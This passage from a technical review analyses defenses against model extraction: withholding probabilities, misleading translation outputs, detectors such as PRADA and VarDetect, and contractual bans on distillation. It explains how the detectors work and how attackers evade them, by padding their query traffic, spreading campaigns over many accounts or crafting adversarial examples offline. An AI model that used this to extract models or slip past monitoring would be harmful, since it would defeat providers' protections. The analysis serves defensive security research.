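| Digits (Juuti and colleagues) | Untargeted | 48% | 65% | 17 |
| Digits (Juuti and colleagues) | Targeted | 16% | 20% | 4 |
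| Traffic signs (Juuti and colleagues) | Targeted | 25% | 35% | 10 |
| CIFAR-10, new method (Shi and colleagues) | Untargeted | 70.8% | 98.7% | 27.9 |
| CIFAR-10, new method (Shi and colleagues) | Targeted | 70.7% | 88.7% | 18.0 |
| CIFAR-10, TEBA (Shi and colleagues) | Untargeted | 55.4% | 56.8% | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-10, TEBA (Shi and colleagues) | Targeted | 29.8% | 31.8% | 2.0 |

Withholding probabilities reduced untargeted transfer by 28 points for the new method, but by less than a point for TEBA and each of the other four older attacks. An output defense may therefore look strong or useless depending on which extraction method researchers test it against.

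The gap between labels and probabilities also depends on how the attacker crafts the images. With a single-step attack, the new method's untargeted transfer rate was 63.5 percent with labels and 64.0 percent with probabilities. The gap was large only when the attack took many steps, possibly because the label-only surrogate's gradient was good at the original photograph but worse further along the path.

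The direction of the effect that Shi and colleagues report agrees with the other studies, but its size is doubtful. For the new method with probabilities, every success rate they report on a 100-class dataset is exactly 1.00 percentage point above the corresponding rate on CIFAR-10, which looks like an error. They also report that untargeted transfer on CIFAR-10 rose from 68.8 percent with 10,000 queries to 99.3 percent with 200,000, in what appears to be the label-only setting. That is hard to reconcile with the rate of 70.8 percent at 150,000 queries, unless the rate rose sharply over the last 50,000.

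### Translation services that return only text

Commercial translation services already withhold probabilities, and attacks built on imitations of them still work better than attacks built on an unrelated model. Wallace and colleagues sent Google, Bing and Systran about 4.5 million English sentences and trained imitations on the German translations. They used the imitations to craft two types of adversarial input. One changed a few words so that a particular word in the translation became its opposite. The other was gibberish that the service would still translate as a threatening or vulgar sentence.

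| Service | Reversed word | Gibberish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google | 22.0% | 17.5% |
| Bing | 12.0% | 14.5% |
| Systran | 23.0% | 11.0% |

Wallace and colleagues define these transfer rates as, of the inputs that fooled the imitation, the share that also fooled the service. But the published percentages fit better if they were calculated from all 200 test sentences. If so, the rates by their definition would be somewhat higher.

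Adversarial inputs built on an independent model trained on public translations transferred to Google 8.8 percent of the time, about half the rate for gibberish inputs built on the imitation model. If that is the right comparison, extraction added roughly 9 points to the transfer rate, even though Google returned only text.

### Misleading translations

Wallace and colleagues tested their defense on a German-to-English model of their own. The defense takes 100 candidate translations, discards those too different from the model's normal translation, and returns the most misleading of the rest. It measures similarity with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how many words and phrases two translations share. Lowering the minimum BLEU score strengthens the defense by allowing answers that are more misleading.

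The imitation model had the same architecture as the target and queried it with the same German sentences that the target had trained on. The researchers crafted gibberish inputs from 400 examples to attack the target. For a baseline, they trained two models on separate halves of the data, and 11.5 percent of attacks transferred between them. Without the defense, 38 percent transferred from the imitation model to the target, so extraction had added 26.5 points. The defense's strongest setting lowered the rate to 27 percent, removing 11 of those 26.5 points, or 42 percent.

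| Similarity threshold | Transfer rate | Share of the increase removed | BLEU between imitation and target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No defense | 38.0% | – | 69.7 |
| 90 | 32.5% | 21% | 63.9 |
| 80 | 29.5% | 32% | 57.8 |
| 70 | 27.0% | 42% | 53.5 |

With 400 examples, the 5.5-point drop at the mildest setting could be due to chance. The 11-point drop at the strongest setting is about three times the standard error, so it is probably real.

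The shares in the table depend heavily on the rough baseline. The two baseline models were each trained on only half the data. Models trained on more data might share more weaknesses, which would make the true baseline higher. The strongest setting would have removed 61 percent of the increase, instead of 42 percent, if the baseline were 20 percent, and 29 percent if it were zero.

The last column gives another reason not to judge a defense by how closely the copy resembles the original. The researchers trained two models independently on the same data, varying only the randomness, and these scored 62.1 BLEU against each other. At the two stronger defense settings, the imitation resembled its target less than that, yet its attacks still transferred at more than twice the rate measured between the two independently trained models.

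The defense makes translations worse for honest customers. In the example Wallace and colleagues give, the service's quality fell from 34.6 to 33.8 BLEU, while the imitation's fell from 34.5 to 32.7. The service also has to generate 100 candidate translations for every sentence and compute a gradient for each, although it can do this in parallel. A company that translates billions of sentences might find the extra computation harder to accept than the loss of quality.

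### What happens when the attacker tries again

A partial reduction in transfer protects much less against an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table applies this formula to the translation experiment.

| Attempts | No defense (38%) | Strongest defense (27%) | Unrelated model (11.5%) |
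| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 38% | 27% | 12% |
| 3 | 76% | 61% | 31% |
| 5 | 91% | 79% | 46% |
| 10 | 99% | 96% | 71% |

Extraction gives the attacker a higher chance of success than using the unrelated model. The defense removes 42 percent of that gain for a single attempt, but only 12 percent of the gain in the chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. To have a 95 percent chance of success, the attacker needs 7 attempts without the defense and 10 with it. An attacker using the unrelated model would need 25.

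Label-only output has a similar effect. On AG News, it reduced first-attempt successes by almost a third, but it lowered the chance of success within five attempts only from 96 to 86 percent.

The attempts are unlikely to be fully independent. Some texts are probably hard to attack however often the attacker rewrites them, because the target classifies them very confidently or because the surrogate has learned the wrong gradient for them. In the extreme case, 27 percent of inputs would be vulnerable to every attempt and the other 73 percent to none. Ten attempts would then succeed no more often than one, so the true success rate after ten attempts on the defended translation model could be anywhere between 27 and 96 percent.

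How much this dependence protects the target varies with the attacker's goal. A spammer who only needs some message to get past a filter can drop one that keeps getting blocked and write another, so the calculation that assumes independence is roughly right. A fraudster who needs one particular transaction approved has fewer alternatives. Both also need some way to learn whether an attempt worked.

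Some attacks can reuse the same phrase on many inputs. Wallace and colleagues found a phrase that made Bing drop the phrase itself and everything after it from the translation in 76 of 100 test sentences. An attacker who finds such a phrase on a surrogate can test it on the target a few times and then reuse it, so a defense that makes most candidate phrases fail would only lengthen the search. Wallace and colleagues didn't test their defense against this type of attack.

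### Defenses without a measured transfer rate

Researchers rarely measure transfer with the more elaborate defenses in place. *Black-Box Dissector* tested surrogates of CIFAR-10 classifiers against Adaptive Misinformation and prediction poisoning, but it did not measure how well adversarial examples transferred under either defense. At the strictest setting of Adaptive Misinformation, the accuracy of an older extraction method's surrogate fell from 74.4 to 55.0 percent, while that of the paper's own surrogate fell only from 80.5 to 74.4 percent. The paper measured transfer with label-only output and neither defense running. In that test, 57.9 percent of the examples from the older method's surrogate fooled the target, compared with 76.6 percent from the new one. These results don't show whether the 19-point loss of accuracy would have made the older surrogate any worse for an attack.

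Newer defenses have the same gap. *MISLEADER* (2025), which protects a classifier with an ensemble of distilled models, reports that it cut surrogates' accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 42 to 47 percent when attackers received probabilities, but by only 8 to 14 percent when they used labels. *D-ADD* notes that one family of extraction attacks produces inaccurate surrogates because its designers wanted adversarial examples, not a working copy, but still measures protection by the surrogate's accuracy, which is the wrong measure for that family.

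Even studies of extraction attacks rarely report transfer results that can be compared across papers. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* reviewed 47 papers on copying image classifiers and tabulated transfer tests from 12. Those tests used perturbation budgets from 0.01 to 0.9 and several methods of crafting adversarial examples, so a high transfer rate in one paper may reflect a larger change to the images rather than a better surrogate. The review leaves out papers that measure only transfer.

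The attackers in the experiments on text classifiers and translation did not account for the defenses and trained on whatever answers they received. This is a small flaw in the label-only tests, because even an attacker who knew about the defense could not recover the missing probabilities from one label, and could only send more queries or choose them better. The flaw is serious in tests of altered outputs. An attacker who knew about the misleading translations could discard suspicious ones or train on several rewordings of each sentence, but Wallace and colleagues tried neither. They also gave the defender an advantage by letting it choose its misleading answers using ten saved versions of a Transformer, the same type of model the imitator used.

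Other studies have tested attackers who know about the defense, but did not measure how well adversarial examples transferred from an extracted surrogate under an output defense. Lee and colleagues measured agreement with the target, and Allouah and colleagues measured mathematical ability. Liu and colleagues trained surrogates on paraphrased or back-translated answers, but checked only their capability, agreement and whether hidden provenance signals survived. *Antidistillation is Cheap* notes that most work on its type of defense still assumes a naive student.

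*TransferBreaker* (2026) measures transfer against an attacker who knows the defense, though the defense changes how the provider fine-tunes a speech recognition model and doesn't alter the model's outputs. Attacks built with only the public base model caused the defended models to get 22 to 33 percent of words wrong. When the attacker trained a surrogate with the same defensive procedure on a different collection of recordings, the error rate rose to between 41 and 49 percent. Access to the target's own training data added only 4 or 5 points. Most of the attacker's gain came from knowing the procedure, so a test against an attacker who didn't know it would have made the defense look far stronger than it was.

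## Whether detection comes before the surrogate is useful

A provider that relies on detection can leave its answers unaltered until the detector raises an alarm, so honest customers lose nothing. But the attacker keeps every answer received before then, so the alarm has to come before the surrogate is good enough to use in an attack.

### How PRADA raises an alarm

Juuti and colleagues' detector, PRADA, keeps a record for each client and never judges a query on its own. After the target classifies a new photograph, PRADA computes its distance from the client's stored photographs in the same class and adds the smallest distance to a list. For images, PRADA uses Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences. To save memory, it stores the new photograph for later comparisons only if it isn't unusually close to one already stored.

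An ordinary client's distances roughly follow a bell curve, while an attacker's cluster around particular values. Suppose an attacker of the road-sign service makes new queries by raising or lowering each of the 3,072 numbers in a photograph by 0.1. Each altered photograph is then 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.5, from its original, so that distance appears repeatedly in the list.

Once the list holds more than 100 distances, PRADA drops those more than three standard deviations from the mean and computes the Shapiro–Wilk statistic on the rest:

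*W* = (Σ *a*ᵢ *x*₍ᵢ₎)² / Σ (*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)²

Here *x*₍ᵢ₎ are the distances sorted from smallest to largest, *x̄* is their mean, and *a*ᵢ are fixed weights based on where sorted values from a normal distribution would fall. *W* is at most 1, and a low value means a poor fit to a normal distribution. With three distances, the weights are −0.707, 0 and 0.707, so distances of 1, 2 and 3 give *W* = 1, while 1, 1 and 3 give 0.75. PRADA repeats the test at every new query and raises an alarm if *W* falls below a threshold δ. Raising δ detects more attackers but also flags more honest customers.

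### The alarm times

Juuti and colleagues tested PRADA on four extraction methods. Three started with photographs (100 for the digit classifier and 430 for the traffic-sign classifier), then used images generated from them. The fourth, which Tramèr and colleagues devised, started with 5,000 images of random pixels, then searched for the boundaries between classes. The table gives the number of queries before PRADA raised an alarm. A false alarm here means at least one alarm in a block of 50 honest queries.

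| Target and threshold | False alarms | Method from the 2016 demonstration | Gradient steps towards random classes | Random colour changes | Random pixels, then boundary search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits, 0.95 | 0.0% | 120 | 140 | – | 5,560 |
| Digits, 0.96 | 0.0% | 120 | 130 | – | 5,560 |
| Traffic signs, 0.87 | 0.0% | 430 | Missed | 550 | 5,020 |
| Traffic signs, 0.90 | 0.6% | 430 | Missed | 480 | 5,020 |
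| Traffic signs, 0.94 | 0.1% | 430 | 440 | 440 | 5,020 |

When PRADA caught an attacker who had started with photographs and then switched to generated images, it did so within 40 queries of the switch for digits and within 120 for traffic signs. How soon PRADA detects an attack therefore depends mostly on how many photographs the attacker has. Someone with 2,000 photographs of traffic signs could probably collect the model's answers to all of them before PRADA had anything to detect. *On the Difficulty of Defending Self-Supervised Learning against Model Extraction* (2022) notes that PRADA does not generalize to attacks that use only natural images.

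The late alarms in the last column do the provider little harm, because that method's surrogates were useless for attacks even after 100,000 queries. The missed attack is more serious, because its gradient steps towards random classes gave the best targeted transfer of the four methods. PRADA detected it on traffic signs only at a threshold of 0.94. The 0.1 percent false-alarm rate at that threshold excludes one kind of honest client that Juuti and colleagues simulated, a car that approaches each sign and sends 30 photographs of it from decreasing distances. This client set off many false alarms at 0.94. Juuti and colleagues accept that PRADA may not be reliable enough for every service.

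A client that knows about the defense can also make its traffic look ordinary by sending extra queries, which Juuti and colleagues estimate at three to ten for each useful one.

### What the attacker holds at the alarm

To estimate how good the surrogate is when PRADA detects the attack, Juuti and colleagues looked at surrogates trained only on the starting photographs. The table compares the transfer rates of these surrogates with those of the best surrogates after about 100,000 queries. Each rate is a share of all the images crafted from the attacker's photographs, with a perturbation budget of 64/255.

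| Target and type of attack | Around the alarm | After about 100,000 queries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Digits, untargeted | Between 20% and 48% | 87.7% |
| Digits, targeted | 6.5% | 39.3% |
| Traffic signs, untargeted | Over 90% | Up to 100% |
| Traffic signs, targeted | 16.9% | 84.8% |

The range for untargeted attacks on digits comes from surrogates trained on 50 and on 500 photographs, because the attacker in the detection test had 100, which falls between them.

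On traffic signs, an alarm after 430 queries comes too late to stop an attacker who will accept any wrong answer, but early enough to stop most targeted attacks, such as making the model classify a stop sign as a yield sign. On digits, an alarm helps against both kinds of attack.

The attacker might have built nearly the same surrogate without sending any queries because, as with the digits, the target's labels for the starting photographs would mostly match labels the attacker assigned by eye. If the service returns only labels, PRADA therefore removed almost everything extraction could have added to the attack.

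This reasoning fails when the attacker can't label the inputs. For example, an attacker can't tell from looking at a transaction how a bank's fraud detector will classify it, so every answer received before the extraction defense raises an alarm gives the attacker useful information.

### Cutting attackers off at the alarm

Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2021) tested the timing more directly in *Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks*. Their monitor, VarDetect, blocked each attacker as soon as it raised an alarm, and they measured how well attacks transferred from the surrogate the attacker had by then.

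VarDetect keeps each client's latest 100 queries. A neural network turns each image into a point described by 32 numbers. The researchers trained the network to place the target's training images in one region and noisy versions of them in another. VarDetect then computes the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures how far the client's points lie, as a group, from those of the training images, and raises an alarm if the MMD exceeds a threshold.

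The attackers queried the target with random pixels, altered versions of a few real images from the task, or unrelated photographs from ImageNet. The table compares surrogates from blocked attackers with those from attackers who made 100,000 queries uninterrupted. Transfer is how often adversarial examples crafted from the test images succeed against the target.

| Target | Queries | Accuracy, blocked | Accuracy, undisturbed | Transfer, blocked | Transfer, undisturbed |
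| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clothing | Random pixels | 7.6% | 25.3% | 42.4% | 60.7% |
| Clothing | Altered real images | 75.5% | 84.7% | 63.1% | 68.7% |
| Clothing | Unrelated photographs | 12.2% | 80.8% | 55.8% | 81.1% |
| Traffic signs | Random pixels | 5.2% | 69.1% | 13.6% | 84.5% |
| Traffic signs | Altered real images | 54.1% | 90.4% | 68.5% | 80.8% |
| Traffic signs | Unrelated photographs | 6.7% | 84.5% | 37.9% | 94.0% |
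| House numbers | Random pixels | 14.6% | 50.7% | 31.5% | 82.5% |
| House numbers | Altered real images | 41.4% | 71.1% | 53.5% | 82.3% |
| House numbers | Unrelated photographs | 15.7% | 82.5% | 26.9% | 92.6% |

(For undisturbed attackers with unrelated photographs, these are the figures in the paper's appendix. Its main text appears to print transfer rates in the accuracy table by mistake.)

Blocking worked best against attackers who used unrelated photographs, reducing their transfer rate by 25 to 66 percentage points. It was much less effective against attackers who started with real images from the task. On traffic signs, their surrogate's accuracy fell from 90 to 54 percent, but its transfer rate fell only from 81 to 69 percent. An unblocked attacker who stopped at 10,000 queries had a only slightly higher transfer rate of 72 percent. In one variant of the attack on house numbers, the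 blocked attacker's surrogate had a transfer rate of 50 percent, compared with 23 to 44 percent for the surrogates that the unblocked attacker obtained with 10,000 to 100,000 queries.

Some of the transfer that remains after detection probably doesn't come from extraction. The blocked surrogate trained on random pixels got 7.6 percent of the clothing images right, which is no better than guessing among ten classes, yet 42 percent of its adversarial examples fooled the target. Changes as large as those in the adversarial examples may often fool the clothing classifier whatever their direction. Pal and colleagues give no rate for random changes or for a surrogate that had never queried the target, so it is unknown what share of extraction's contribution VarDetect removed.

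The VarDetect paper gives the alarm threshold as 0.25 in one place and 0.5 in another. The difference matters to honest customers, because at 0.25 VarDetect also flagged those who sent kinds of traffic sign missing from the training data.

Other detectors need about as few queries, or fewer. *HODA* (Sadeghzadeh, Sobhanian and colleagues, 2021) saves copies of the target model from several points in its training and checks how early each queried image gets its final label. Most ordinary images get it early but few attackers' images do, and 100 queries are enough to tell the difference. *FDINet* (2023) reports alarms after 50 queries. Faster alarms should help most when the attacker has no relevant data. An attacker who already has 430 labelled images of traffic signs loses little if the alarm comes at query 50 instead of query 430.

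### Queries unlike the service's usual inputs

A provider can also check whether each query, taken alone, looks like an input the model was built for. In *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019) built such a filter against Knockoff Nets, an extraction method that sends large numbers of everyday photographs as queries. They took an image classifier already trained on ImageNet, replaced its last layer, and trained the new layer to separate the target's training images from 90,000 ImageNet photographs. In the test, the attacker queried with 10,000 other ImageNet photographs.

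When the filter flags a query, the service shuffles the probabilities among the classes before returning them. The last column of the table gives the surrogate's accuracy if the filter flags every query from the attacker.

| Target | Attacker's queries flagged | Honest queries let through | Surrogate accuracy, no filter | Surrogate accuracy, all answers shuffled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic signs | 99% | 99% | 94.8% | 18.8% |
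| Retina scans | 99% | 99% | 53.5% | 28.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 96% | 96% | 88.2% | 2.9% |
| Bird species | 93% | 93% | 70.9% | 20.1% |
| Caltech (256 kinds of object) | 63% | 56% | 72.7% | 29.6% |

A filter of this kind nearly removes the timing problem, because it can spoil the first answer. It also works regardless of which account sends the query. But honest customers would get shuffled answers to 1 percent of their traffic sign queries and 7 percent of their bird queries.

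Atli and colleagues didn't measure transfer, and the CIFAR-10 result is a reason for caution. The surrogate's accuracy was 2.9 percent, below the 10 percent expected from guessing among ten classes. It had apparently learned to avoid the right class, which it could only do by learning something about which class was right, so its gradients might still be useful to an attacker.

The filter failed on Caltech because 42 percent of Caltech's categories are also in ImageNet, so the attacker's photographs looked like ordinary traffic. Atli and colleagues expect any method of this type to do no better than guessing against an attacker who has plenty of data similar to the target's training data. They consider such an attacker realistic, since public datasets, search engines and data vendors can supply unlabelled data from almost any field. This is close to the normal case for adversarial attacks,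 because attackers usually already have images to alter, such as photographs of stop signs.

Services that accept a wide range of legitimate inputs are also hard to protect this way. *On the Difficulty of Defending Self-Supervised Learning against Model Extraction* makes this point about general-purpose image encoders, which turn pictures into numbers for other programs to use. Almost any picture is a legitimate input to such an encoder.

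Jiang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Defense Framework Against Model Extraction Attacks*, flag queries based on the target's confidence. They also train the target adversarially before deployment, and find that this forces an attacker to send more queries, which gives the detector more chances to catch the attack. Adversarial training also makes the target harder to fool, which may help more against a surrogate attack than detection does.

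### Near-duplicate queries

An attacker can also do without a surrogate by sending the target many variants of one image. Juuti and colleagues calculated that one such method needs several thousand queries for each adversarial digit and several hundred for each traffic sign. Those queries closely resemble one another, and *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) describes a detector for them.

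Chen and colleagues' detector uses a neural network to encode each image as a short list of numbers, with similar lists for images that look similar, even if one is slightly rotated. For each new query, it averages the distances between the query's list and those of the client's most similar earlier queries, and flags the query if the average is too small. Chen and colleagues assume that the provider cancels the account whenever a query is flagged, so they measure protection by how many accounts an attacker has to open to make one adversarial example.

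An attacker can train a surrogate without sending near-duplicate queries. The 2016 method does send them, because it repeatedly alters the same images, and a detector called SEAT is designed to catch this kind of extraction. But Sadeghzadeh and colleagues point out that SEAT is ineffective when the attacker queries with natural images that don't resemble one another. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their own detector cannot catch an adversarial example crafted entirely offline on a surrogate. They propose combining it with ensemble adversarial training, which trains the target on adversarial examples crafted on other models.

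Near-duplicate detection thus protects mainly against the direct attack. By making that attack more expensive, it may even push attackers towards surrogates.

### Language-model traffic

Detectors designed for images can fail completely on text. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) ran PRADA on the distances between encoded text queries. It raised alarms on 51.6 percent of honest users' query streams and 49.0 percent of attackers', so an alarm did not help identify attackers.

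One way to detect extraction is to test whole windows of traffic. The provider encodes the latest 1,500 queries as points and measures their distance from samples of past honest queries, using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It raises an alarm if this distance is larger than 95 percent of the distances between honest samples. Across 14 pairings of extraction queries with ordinary ones, the test flagged every window that held only extraction queries and 0.3 percent of honest windows.

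The test can't raise an alarm until a window is full. When windows mixed queries from several customers and one query in ten came from an extraction attempt, the test caught 93.6 percent of windows of 1,500 queries but only 4.8 percent of windows of 100. It easily caught windows made up entirely of extraction queries at every size tested. An alarm after 1,500 queries would be fairly early for text classifiers, since the smallest extraction that He and colleagues ran took 7,098 queries. But an alarm on mixed traffic doesn't identify the account responsible, and the attacker can keep querying while the provider looks for it. In one follow-up test, Liu, Guo and Dong measured the surrogate's accuracy and agreement, but not how well adversarial examples transferred.

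Monitoring accounts one at a time may miss extraction altogether. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, developed monitors on a million messages from real chatbot users and found that account-by-account monitors caught essentially none of the campaigns spread over many accounts. A monitor that compared accounts caught simple campaigns in 86 to 100 percent of weeks, but it became unreliable when the attacker's accounts were a small share of those monitored, as they would be at a large provider. It also analyzed traffic a week at a time, so an attacker could collect a week's answers before being detected.

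Student models trained on answers from campaigns that escaped all of Khilar's detectors gained at most 42 percent as much mathematical ability as students from an easily detected campaign. That loss would matter to a competitor, but it is unclear whether it would matter to someone who wants a surrogate for adversarial attacks, for the same reasons that accuracy is a poor guide to transfer.

### False alarms among a million customers

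Suppose the road-sign service has a million customers, and ten of them are extracting its model. Its detector catches all ten and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the honest customers. The result is about 1,000 false alarms and 10 genuine ones, so only about 1 percent of alarms are genuine. If each review takes half an hour, the provider's staff need about 500 hours to find the ten attackers, who can keep querying in the meantime. Automatic blocking would avoid the delay but cut off about 100 honest customers for each attacker. The false-positive rate would have to be 0.001 percent for half the alarms to be genuine.

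The example counts each customer once, but published false-alarm rates are often per image or per block of queries. Chen and colleagues set their threshold to flag 0.1 percent of training images, and they acknowledge that a real service might need a lower rate. If each of the million customers sent 100 images, a rate of 0.1 percent per image would produce 100,000 false flags. PRADA's 0.1 percent is per block of 50 queries. A customer who sends 6,000 queries fills 120 blocks, so if the blocks were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.999¹²⁰, or 11 percent. In practice, false alarms probably cluster within customers, so fewer customers would be flagged, but each of them more often.

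A measured false-alarm rate of zero is weak evidence when the test is small. PRADA's 0.0 percent on digits comes from only 15 simulated clients, so the true rate could be as high as 18 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. Khilar applies the same caution to a test with no false alarms in 960 windows of traffic. Because the windows came from only 24 weeks, the true rate could be as high as about 12 percent.

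Honest customers can also have good reasons to behave like attackers. In Khilar's tests, some groups ran a standard set of school mathematics questions through several accounts, as a company comparing models might. One detector flagged these groups in about 80 percent of weeks, as often as it flagged extraction.

A provider can reduce false alarms by loosening the threshold or waiting for more queries, but either change gives the attacker more answers. When Juuti and colleagues lowered PRADA's threshold on traffic signs from 0.94 to 0.87, it detected queries made with random colour changes after 550 queries instead of 440, and it never detected those made with gradient steps.

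## What contractual bans on distillation can and cannot do

A provider's terms of service give it the right to act when it detects extraction. The terms can also forbid customers from using the model's outputs to train another model on their own computers, which the provider can't detect. The wording differs between providers, and sometimes between two documents from the same company.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forbid

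The May 2025 version of OpenAI's *Services Agreement* bars business customers from using outputs to develop AI models "that compete with OpenAI's products and services". It exempts models that mainly classify or organize data, as long as the customer doesn't distribute or sell them. A separate clause forbids reverse engineering, which the agreement defines to include "model extraction or stealing attacks". ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, lists a newer version that took effect in January 2026, so some of this wording may have changed.

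Anthropic has both a narrow ban and a broad one. Its *Commercial Terms of Service*, which cover its API, forbid customers to train "competing AI models" or "reverse engineer or duplicate the Services". The terms also require customers to follow Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which forbids using outputs "to train an AI model" without prior authorization, whether or not the model competes with Anthropic's. The current policy took effect on November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*.

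Google has a similar pair of documents. Its *Terms of Service* (2026) forbid using AI-generated content from its services "to develop machine learning models or related AI technology". Its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2025), which are for developers, forbid only developing models that compete with Google's services. The additional terms prevail where the two documents conflict, so a developer could argue that only competing models are banned. Google could reply that the documents don't conflict, because a developer can obey both.

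| Terms | Training on outputs | Copying the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, business agreement | Forbidden for competing models; private classifiers exempt | "Model extraction or stealing attacks" forbidden |
| Anthropic, commercial terms | Forbidden for competing models | Reverse engineering and duplication forbidden |
| Anthropic, usage policy | Forbidden for any AI model without authorization | No separate clause |
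| Google, general terms | Forbidden for any machine learning model | Reverse engineering to extract proprietary information forbidden |
| Google, Gemini API terms | Forbidden for competing models | Attempts to "reverse engineer, extract or replicate" forbidden |

### Whether a private surrogate breaks the terms

Suppose an online marketplace uses one of these companies' language models to screen listings for scams. A fraudster opens an account with the same company, asks the model to judge several thousand listings, and trains a small classifier on the answers. The fraudster never shows the classifier to anyone and uses it only to find wording that the marketplace's screening will miss.

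This surrogate doesn't compete with a language model, so a ban on competing models doesn't cover it. It also seems to fit OpenAI's exception for private classifiers. OpenAI would have to rely on its ban on model extraction, a term the agreement doesn't define. The same clause also covers other attempts to discover the "underlying components" of the service, so the fraudster could argue that extraction means finding out how the model is built, not imitating its answers to one question. Anthropic's usage policy and Google's general terms cover the surrogate much more clearly.

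An honest marketplace might do the same thing to save money. It could have the language model label several thousand listings and then train a small, cheap classifier on the labels. OpenAI's exception allows this. Anthropic's position is harder to work out. Its help article *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* tells customers that they may train models that don't compete with Anthropic's, and gives content categorization and anomaly detection as examples. But the article also says that training requires written permission, and its list of prohibited uses includes "using Outputs as training targets", which is how the marketplace would use Claude's labels.

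The fraudster differs from the honest marketplace in purpose, which other clauses address. Anthropic forbids fraud, spam, unauthorized jailbreaking and the use of multiple accounts to avoid detection. OpenAI forbids illegal uses and bypassing its safety measures. Google forbids phishing, as well as "adversarial prompting" outside its own testing programs. Most attacks on these companies' models would break one of these rules even without a ban on distillation.

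A ban on training on a model's answers mainly lets the provider act while the fraudster is still collecting them, instead of waiting for the attack. Without the ban, the provider has less basis to act that early, because the first several thousand queries look harmless and asking a model whether a listing is a scam is not in itself abuse. The provider still can't see the training and has to infer it from the queries.

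Anthropic's help article justifies the ban on distillation by saying that models trained on Claude's outputs may lack Claude's safety measures, that the company can't monitor how people use those models, and that customers shouldn't use its services to build direct competitors. Adversarial attacks aren't among the reasons it gives. A small private surrogate hardly raises the first two concerns, since only the attacker uses it, and doesn't raise the third.

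### Deterrence

A ban should deter a rival company more than an attacker, because the rival has a business to lose. Even so, many developers have ignored the bans. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) describes many datasets and models built from the outputs of OpenAI's models, including one openly named GPT4All. Rivals in another country may worry even less about an American contract. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that seven Chinese labs had run distillation campaigns against Claude, according to *Destillationsvorwurf gegen einen API-Kunden* (Cornelißen, 2026), an article on a German technology site.

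The fraudster has already decided to commit a crime, so a breach of contract adds almost nothing to the risk. Security researchers have more to lose from a breach because they publish their methods under their own names, work for institutions with legal departments, and need their accounts for the next project. The ban therefore probably deters researchers most, although they are the least likely of the three to do harm.

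### Closing accounts

Providers can close an account without going to court and with little evidence. Anthropic may warn, slow down, suspend or terminate users if it suspects that they "may have violated" its policy. Google promises advance notice and a chance to respond where reasonably possible, and lets users appeal. OpenAI has used this power against misuse other than distillation. Henderson and Lemley mention a developer OpenAI banned for building a chatbot that imitated a presidential candidate.

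A provider could stop serving a customer even without a ban on distillation. Anthropic, for example, may end a commercial contract for any reason with 30 days' notice. The ban allows it to suspend access immediately, which matters because an extraction attempt that needs only a few thousand queries could finish well within 30 days.

Losing the account hurts a company that has built a product on the API. It also stops a distillation campaign that needs millions more answers, at least until the company running it finds another way in. The fraudster loses less, because the answers already collected are enough to train some surrogate, and trying to fool the marketplace's screening only requires posting a listing there. A closed account is a bigger obstacle for someone who wants to jailbreak a chatbot, because they have to return to the chatbot to do it.

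### Suing for breach

To sue, the provider has to know who the customer is, show that the customer accepted the terms, and prove that the customer trained a model on the outputs. That is much easier with a rival that sells its model than with a fraudster who gave a false name.

The contracts also differ in how much a provider could recover. Anthropic's terms exclude lost profits and limit damages to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, as far as the law permits. If the fraudster had spent $500 on queries, Anthropic could claim at most $500 for the breach. The same limit would apply to a rival that had used the answers to build a product worth far more. Under OpenAI's terms, by contrast, customers who break the restrictions on use can owe lost profits, and their cap on total damages doesn't apply to wilful misconduct.

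Both companies can also ask a court for an injunction ordering the defendant to stop. This could be worth more than damages against a rival, which might have to withdraw its model, but it does little against a fraudster who has already crafted the adversarial examples. Both companies send most other disputes to arbitration, which seldom produces a public ruling, so even successful claims might do little to settle what the bans mean.

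### Whether a court would enforce the ban

Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, think most bans on distillation would fare badly in an American court. When they published their article in 2025, no developer had sought damages or an injunction under its terms of use, so they based this prediction on related areas of law.

Showing that a contract exists is usually the easy part. Most US courts hold users to a website's terms if the link to them was conspicuous. In *Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025), a federal appeals court said that terms are enforceable when users must click to accept them, but not when they merely appear somewhere on a site. Notices beside a sign-in button fall in between. Henderson and Lemley note that people who open a Claude account must accept the terms.

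But a contract binds only the people who made it. In *Meta Platforms v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal court in California rejected Meta's claim that Bright Data had breached its terms by scraping Facebook and Instagram, because Bright Data could reach the public posts without logging in. The same reasoning may protect some attackers. A spammer can probe an email filter by sending messages through it, without agreeing to the filter maker's terms. Customers can also post a model's answers online, where a third party who never accepted the terms can collect them and train on them. This is more useful to a competitor than to an attacker, because an attacker usually wants answers to particular queries.

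Henderson and Lemley's main objection is that the providers probably don't own what they are trying to protect. Copyright generally requires a human author, so under current law the companies probably can't claim it in their models' outputs. OpenAI and Anthropic also assign any rights they have in the outputs to the customer, and Google says it won't claim ownership of original content that its services generate. A contract claim rests on state law, which federal copyright law can override under a doctrine called preemption. Courts in some parts of the country won't enforce a contract that forbids copying something copyright leaves free to copy, though courts elsewhere may.

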